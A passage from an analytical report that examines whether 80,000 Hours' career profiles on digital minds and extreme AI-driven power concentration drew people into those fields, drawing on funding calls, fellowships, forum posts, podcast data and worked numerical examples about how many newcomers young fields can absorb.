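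The next public funding round was broader. Longview Philanthropy invited proposals until 2 July 2026 and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, lasting 6 to 18 months. It listed twelve areas, including secret loyalties, law-following AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and field-building. It said most of these areas already had active research communities, which it wanted to push to take much more capable AI seriously. An established surveillance law scholar could win one of these grants and join the field without changing specialty, so the next headcount could be much higher.

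Longview also offered individuals funding, usually for about three months, to learn the subject or move into it. It hoped to attract people such as founders, professors who wanted time off from teaching, former intelligence officers, and investigative journalists. Few people in these groups are students or recent graduates, who make up much of 80,000 Hours' website audience. The round closed only three months before October 2026, so its grants are unlikely to have affected any of the counts above.

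Coefficient Giving also offered money. Under Hadshar's announcement, the employee who hoped the field would grow tenfold invited people with plans to apply to the employee's team for career-transition funding. This was one of the few ways someone could have gone straight from the profile to a grant, and Coefficient Giving's records might show whether anyone did.

Training is patchier than for digital minds. At MATS, Drago and Laine lead a group of fellows and propose projects such as finding an economic indicator that would show AI permanently replacing workers, or forms of redistribution that would last longer than cash payments. Fellows meet each mentor for half an hour a week and must produce work for them to comment on. The Center for AI Safety runs a three-month paid fellowship for scholars in economics, law and international relations, which covers the distribution of power and wealth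 among other questions. The Future of Life Foundation has run a fellowship on AI tools for human reasoning. Only the MATS group focuses mainly on the dynamics in Hadshar's profile.

There is even less public information on jobs. Hadshar wrote that there "certainly aren't many", and no count of vacancies had been found by 7 October 2026.

### Looking for the listing's readers

The best evidence should be the responses to Forethought's expression-of-interest form, because the profile sent interested readers there. Forethought doesn't appear to have published how many people filled it in or what prompted them. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, since people could also have found the form on Forethought's website. Applications to Longview's funding round may be better evidence. Longview asked everyone who wanted career funding to explain in 200 words why they wanted to work on the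 subject, and some of them may have named the profile. Longview hasn't released those answers either.

The clearest citation of 80,000 Hours' profile by someone in the field is in the EuroSafeAI post, which recommends it and a survey by Formation Research as articles on the threats. But the writer doesn't describe the profile as a reason for entering the field. The only influence the writer acknowledges in any detail is Davidson's. The writer, who has a technical background, was surprised by how closely the argument about coups matches the argument about AI takeover, and quotes Davidson's side-by-side version of the two.

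Stead and Hobbs also seem to have started working on the topic after the listing. Their 2026 paper, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, sets out a framework for policymakers, and in it they describe themselves as being at the beginning of their work in the area. They call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" and thank Hadshar for comments on a draft. They don't say what first interested them. It could have been the profile, the dispute, or a conversation with Hadshar, who would have been worth consulting even if she had never written for 80,000 Hours.

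The spread of Hadshar's vocabulary is another possible trace. In 2026 Longview, the EuroSafeAI writer, and Stead and Hobbs all used the phrase "extreme power concentration" or something close to it, but the words are ordinary, and Forethought also used them on its form. Her more distinctive phrase, "epistemic interference", would be better evidence, but it doesn't seem to have spread. Longview writes about a distorted information environment, the EuroSafeAI writer about ideological power, and Stead and Hobbs about "epistemic and ideological disempowerment".

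Small Wars Journal also reposted the list for readers interested in military affairs, who are outside the list's usual audience. Forethought and Longview were both looking for people with national security experience, so the repost could plausibly have brought the listing to someone useful, though it isn't known whether it did.

80,000 Hours has kept returning to the subject on its podcast. Its topic archive lists 11 episodes under "AI-enabled power grabs" between October 2025 and July 2026, nearly half of the 23 it released in that period, going by the episode numbers. But the tag is loose. It covers interviews about Chinese AI and American safety laws, and it leaves out the April 2025 interview with Davidson about coups. Judging by their titles, only two of the 11 are mainly about how AI could end people's political power: David Duvenaud's in January and Hadshar's in March. In her introduction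 to the Hadshar episode, Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote that the most important political question might be whether elections continue to matter at all. A listener could easily have taken up the subject after hearing that, without ever seeing a list of problems.

### Eight days in April

Forethought published the coups paper on 16 April 2025, the same day 80,000 Hours released its interview with Davidson. The short profile followed on 24 April. Anyone who took up the subject that summer could have come across all three, so comparing the field before and after the listing would mostly measure their combined effect. The digital minds profile summarised research that had been public for years, so a sudden rise in work just after it would have been easier to notice.

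The rewritten profile might offer a second chance to see whether a listing draws people into the field, but its date is unclear. The 80,000 Hours archive dates the update to October 2025, while the audio version came out on 12 December. By then, growth in the field could have had other causes. The EuroSafeAI writer notes that speakers at alignment workshops now regularly mention power concentration, and that OpenAI's charter and Anthropic both treat it as a serious concern. The workshops and AI companies probably reach more potential researchers than a career adviser does.

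The people who wrote the research are also hard to separate from those who made the listing. Hadshar belongs to both groups. In *New 80k problem profile* she thanks Davidson for his help, along with Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud and Nora Ammann. Suppose someone writes to Hadshar after reading the profile, and she introduces them to a colleague who offers them a project. 80,000 Hours could credit its listing and Forethought could credit its research, so adding the two claims together would count one recruit twice.

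The advice makes the evidence even harder to interpret. Hadshar told most readers not to work on the problem directly, so if few people have joined the field, readers may have either ignored the profile or followed its advice. Her main hope was that people in AI companies and AI governance would keep the danger in mind. If an official dropped a plan to put all AI development under one agency after reading the profile, that would be a success by her standard, but it would add nobody to the field. Finding such cases would require asking people in those jobs whether they had considered power concentration in a particular decision, and where they had learned to do so.

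### How does it compare with digital minds?

The two listings gave readers nearly opposite messages. 80,000 Hours wanted more people to focus their careers on digital minds and build a research field, though it gave the problem a weaker label.

| | Digital minds | Extreme power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | September 2024 | October 2025, after a short one in April |
| Label | "Sometimes recommended" | "Recommended - highest priority" |
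| Advice | More people should build careers in the field | Most people should only keep the risk in mind |
| Baseline count | A few dozen on the most useful questions (2024) | A few dozen, fewer full time (about September 2025) |
| Latest count | Fewer than 50 full time (January 2026) | Perhaps a dozen full time (2026) |
| Direct evidence | A reading guide recommends the profile | A researcher's post recommends the profile |

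Power concentration has the stronger label but seems to have fewer full-time workers than digital minds, as one would expect if readers had followed the advice and ignored the label. However, the digital minds profile came out a year before the full profile on power concentration, and researchers had been working on digital minds for longer. The two latest counts are also guesses by different people, neither of whom published a list of names.

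Longview Philanthropy may be in the best position to make a fairer comparison. Its *Request for Proposals* on digital minds closed on 24 July 2026, 22 days after its call on power concentration. Both asked applicants for career funding to explain what motivated them, so Longview could check how often each group mentioned 80,000 Hours. The digital minds form also asked what applicants would do without the money. Longview's published requirements for power concentration don't include that question, so it probably knows less about how many of the power concentration applicants were already on their way into the field.

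## When is it too early to send people to a problem?

When 80,000 Hours created its "emerging challenges" category, it invited readers into fields that could employ very few of them. Whether that was wise depends on how much a few early entrants can help a field, and on what happens to the people who can't find work in it.

### The case for going early

*Is AI welfare work puntable*, a forum post on whether such work can be put off, argues that a field's first researchers have an outsized influence on its methods and reputation, so recruiting careful people early could stop eccentric or unreliable ones from dominating the field. AI companies may also be easier to persuade now, while welfare measures cost them little, than when a measure would make a valuable product worse. But norms tend to stick, and people who start while so little is known could easily adopt bad ones.

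Early workers also find things out for everyone else, as 80,000 Hours hopes they will. Someone who spends two years on a subject and concludes that it's hopeless may save many other people that time. A negative result does little for a CV, so few people will look for one unless someone encourages them.

Career advisers are often the only ones with a reason to send people to a problem early. People usually discover a line of work because an employer advertises it, and employers advertise work that somebody will pay for. When Longview announced the 2025 funding round in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, it saw "no obvious existing talent pipeline" and chose to try a variety of approaches and see which worked. A listing is a similar bet, but the adviser risks little, and the readers who act on it lose the most if it fails.

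### The case for waiting

80,000 Hours made much of this case itself in its October 2024 update, where it called careers on emerging problems high-variance. It warned newcomers that they would probably have to chart their own course, because there were few organisations or jobs to join, and that they could shape a young field badly. It concluded that such a career was "certainly not everyone's best option" but could be extremely promising for people with the right background and aptitudes.

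The update doesn't specify the background or the aptitudes. Robert Long of Eleos AI was a bit more specific about digital minds when he spoke to Rodriguez. He wants people who combine philosophical and technical skill, which Eleos is short of, and who start things unprompted, but he doesn't require any particular background. He also thinks the field is so small that anyone who reads its literature seriously soon gets ahead. Finding paid work on digital minds is harder than becoming well informed about them.

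Long also worries that the public will associate AI consciousness with wild speculation or psychedelics, and he says people get confused about the subject very quickly. A listing could make this association more likely if it attracted enthusiasts faster than anyone could train them. For power concentration, the equivalent danger is that careless writing provokes a partisan fight or gives someone ideas for seizing power.

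Sending people to a problem also takes them away from the fields they would otherwise have joined. *Is AI welfare work puntable* guesses that the world spends 50 to 100 times less on AI welfare than on AI safety, so a little money could make a big difference. But it considers talent much scarcer than money, so moving people out of AI safety would be a significant loss to that field.

The post gives a rough numerical example. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity reflects long and well before making permanent choices, and 5 if it doesn't. Making the worse future 1% better is worth 0.05. Making the better future one percentage point more likely is worth 0.95, or 19 times as much. On these figures, someone who could do either equally well should try to prevent an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, and leave AI welfare for later. But this holds only if the worse future is still good.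 The post also points out that a civilisation could spread through space without sound AI welfare policies and produce something very bad, and preventing that would be worth much more than 0.05.

The answer may also depend on the type of work. *Is AI welfare work puntable* proposes mostly leaving the hard technical and philosophical questions until far more capable AI can help, but starting now on building the field among fairly narrow groups, taking small legal and policy steps, and deciding priorities. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* partly accepts the argument for delay, but also sees plenty to do now on legal frameworks and on preventing bad institutions from becoming permanent. If they're right, a lawyer or an event organiser could usefully enter the field today, while a philosopher of consciousness could wait. Fenwick's profile emphasises technical research, so it steers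 many readers towards work that *Is AI welfare work puntable* would mostly postpone.

### An invented example

Suppose a reader can take a secure post in an established field and do 5 units of good over five years. The reader could instead enter a young field, where a newcomer who finds a supervisor has a 10% chance of helping to found something useful. Success would be worth 100 units and failure nothing. The young field then offers 10 units on average, twice as much as the secure post. The secure post is better only if the chance of success is below 5%.

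Now suppose the young field can supervise ten newcomers, and anyone else who tries to join spends five years achieving nothing. The table shows the total gain or loss, in units of good, compared with everyone taking secure posts.

| Chance of success with a supervisor | 10 people enter | 20 enter | 40 enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −10 | −60 | −160 |
| 10% | +50 | 0 | −100 |
| 20% | +150 | +100 | 0 |

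At a 10% chance, the gain disappears when there are two entrants for every place. If the field could supervise 20 people instead of ten, the gain would disappear at 40 entrants instead of 20. At a 4% chance, it's a mistake to send even as many people as the field can supervise.

Whenever the young field is worth entering at all, the best number of entrants is ten, not the break-even number, because an eleventh adds nothing there and gives up 5 units elsewhere. But individual readers have no reason to stop at ten. If 15 people compete for the ten places, each has a two-in-three chance of getting one and can expect about 6.7 units, which is still more than the 5 they would get elsewhere. All 15 are making a sensible choice, yet the group gains only 25 units, half of what ten entrants would have gained. An adviser is better placed than any of them to see how many people are competing.

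The example assumes a heavy loss for people who don't find a place. If they gave up after a year and took the secure post, each would lose 1 unit instead of 5, and 60 people could enter before the gain disappeared. Having more entrants also lets the field choose among them. If picking the best ten of those 60 raised the chance of success from 10% to 15%, the total gain would be 50 units, the same as if only ten people had entered with no selection.

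If someone turns down the secure post, the runner-up will fill it. If the runner-up would do the job 80% as well, the established field would lose only 1 unit, and a chance of just over 1% in the young field would justify the move. A runner-up that good is plausible for junior positions. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 fellowships, or about 17 for each place, in another young field, which studies how AI systems can cooperate. Applications were up 35% on the year before. For senior people, the runner-up may be much worse, or there may not be one.

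It can be worth sending a few people to explore a problem even if they are likely to fail. Suppose five scouts each spend two years on a problem, giving up 10 units of secure work in total, and have a 10% chance of discovering room for 20 more people, each of whom would do 10 units more good there than elsewhere. That discovery would be worth 200 units, so the scouting is worth 20 on average, even if the scouts achieve nothing else. But this depends on the scouts reporting honestly, and people who have given up a secure career for a subject have a reason to find it promising.

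Whether it is too early to send people to a problem also depends on whether they can report back in time for others to act. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Todd said that exploring and building skills matter less when someone has fewer years left to use the results. He would still plan over at least five to ten years, and estimates that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time spent in four or five years. If the most important decisions about AI are five years away, a scout who takes four years to report back leaves others only a year to follow.

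### How many newcomers can these fields take?

The example depends heavily on the number of supervised places, and the best recent evidence on this comes from AI safety. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior people and too few senior ones to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to hire can give each senior researcher only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. So organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they know, and someone who arrives through an article on a website has neither.

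These are impressions from interviews, mostly about technical work, and MATS benefits from a finding that fellowships matter because it promotes them to funders. But the complaint about a shortage of supervisors comes from a field that McAleese counts at about 1,100 people. Digital minds and power concentration are far smaller fields, and their shortage of supervisors is unlikely to be milder.

The interviewees also expected that within two to five years, as AI systems take over routine tasks, demand would fall for junior technical work and rise for people who can set a research direction. A student who read the digital minds profile in 2024 and followed its advice to prepare for several years might finish at about the time junior demand is expected to fall. When asked on the forum whether the predictions in the 2024 edition had come true, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but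 thought they had been right in direction.

Longview Philanthropy sees the shortage of people as the main obstacle in digital minds, but it expected its 2026 career fellowships to go mostly to degree students and people who already had a mentor, with a few for exceptional people exploring new projects. Universities and mentors whom applicants have already found would therefore do most of the supervision. Longview also invited proposals from organisations that would supervise independent technical researchers, though even with its funding, someone would still have to find senior staff for them.

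Funders and organisers gave newcomers rather different impressions in 2026. Longview (2026) told forum readers who had been holding off that this was a good time to get involved. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* warned that promising research questions are harder to identify than in AI safety and career paths are less clear. Longview had grants to award and Cambridge had 15 places, which may explain some of the difference.

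Some newcomers don't need a research supervisor. MATS's listing *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* advertised for capable generalists to run events for Eleos, such as a workshop to interest legal experts in AI welfare. An experienced organiser would presumably need much less guidance than a new researcher. But there are still few places, because Eleos is small.

#### One person's way in

In October 2025 a forum member who writes as guneyulasturker was planning to found an organisation to build the field of AI welfare. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building*, guneyulasturker (2025) asked how people building the field could avoid repeating errors from AI safety, such as a talent pipeline designed too much for researchers.

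By June 2026, guneyulasturker's plan had changed. They had applied for a grant to start the organisation but received career-transition funding from Longview instead, which they called "for the best". "Semi-random networking" that wasn't aimed at finding a job led to contract work for the Future Impact Group, and then to a position as an early employee at PRISM and Cambridge Digital Minds. This took less than a year. It required a funder willing to pay for the search and organisations able to offer work, and 80,000 Hours' readers had far less access to either when the profile came out in September 2024.

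*Why I'm working on AI welfare*, an earlier account by someone working with Long, describes research and talks with AI companies as one part of making the arrival of advanced AI go well. That writer had a senior collaborator from early on. Both accounts come from people who got into the field, and people who gave up after a year of applications have less reason to write a forum post about it.

### Middle courses

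An adviser can list a problem without recruiting for it, roughly as 80,000 Hours does with extreme power concentration. Doing so warns people whose decisions could make the problem worse, and almost nobody gives up a career for it. But because few people try working on the problem, the adviser learns little about whether it is tractable. This approach also relies on readers to remember the advice as well as the problem's rank, and many seem not to.

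Another possibility is to ask for part-time work. Sentient Futures planned an eight-week programme for February to April 2026 with 39 mentors, in which people could join a mentor's project or propose their own, on artificial sentience among other subjects. Longview's career fellowships can pay for academics to teach fewer courses. In the example, a person who leaves after eight weeks has lost almost nothing, but they may not have learned much either. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed thought that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

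People can also work in a neighbouring field first, as Fenwick suggests when he recommends AI safety. They get a salary and supervision from a field that has more of both, and their skills remain useful if digital minds research never takes off. But some will stay there permanently, which would leave digital minds research with fewer full-time people at a stage when a few could shape it.

A more cautious adviser would wait until fellowships exist. For digital minds, that would have meant publishing in mid-2025, when Longview opened its career fellowships, or in 2026, when organised training began. Waiting probably wouldn't have delayed the fellowships, since the people who set them up already worked on the subject, but it would have given some applicants at least a year less to prepare. Waiting could be worse in a field without organisations like Eleos and Longview, because the first fellowship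 might depend on somebody reading the article. For power concentration, waiting would have withheld a warning from people at AI companies who didn't need a fellowship to act on it.

Another option, suggested by the example, is to publish an estimate of how many newcomers a field can absorb this year and revise it as places open. The estimate would be a guess, and readers deciding whether to apply still couldn't tell how many others were doing the same. Advisers on one-to-one calls could use it more easily because they at least know how many people they have already sent to the field.
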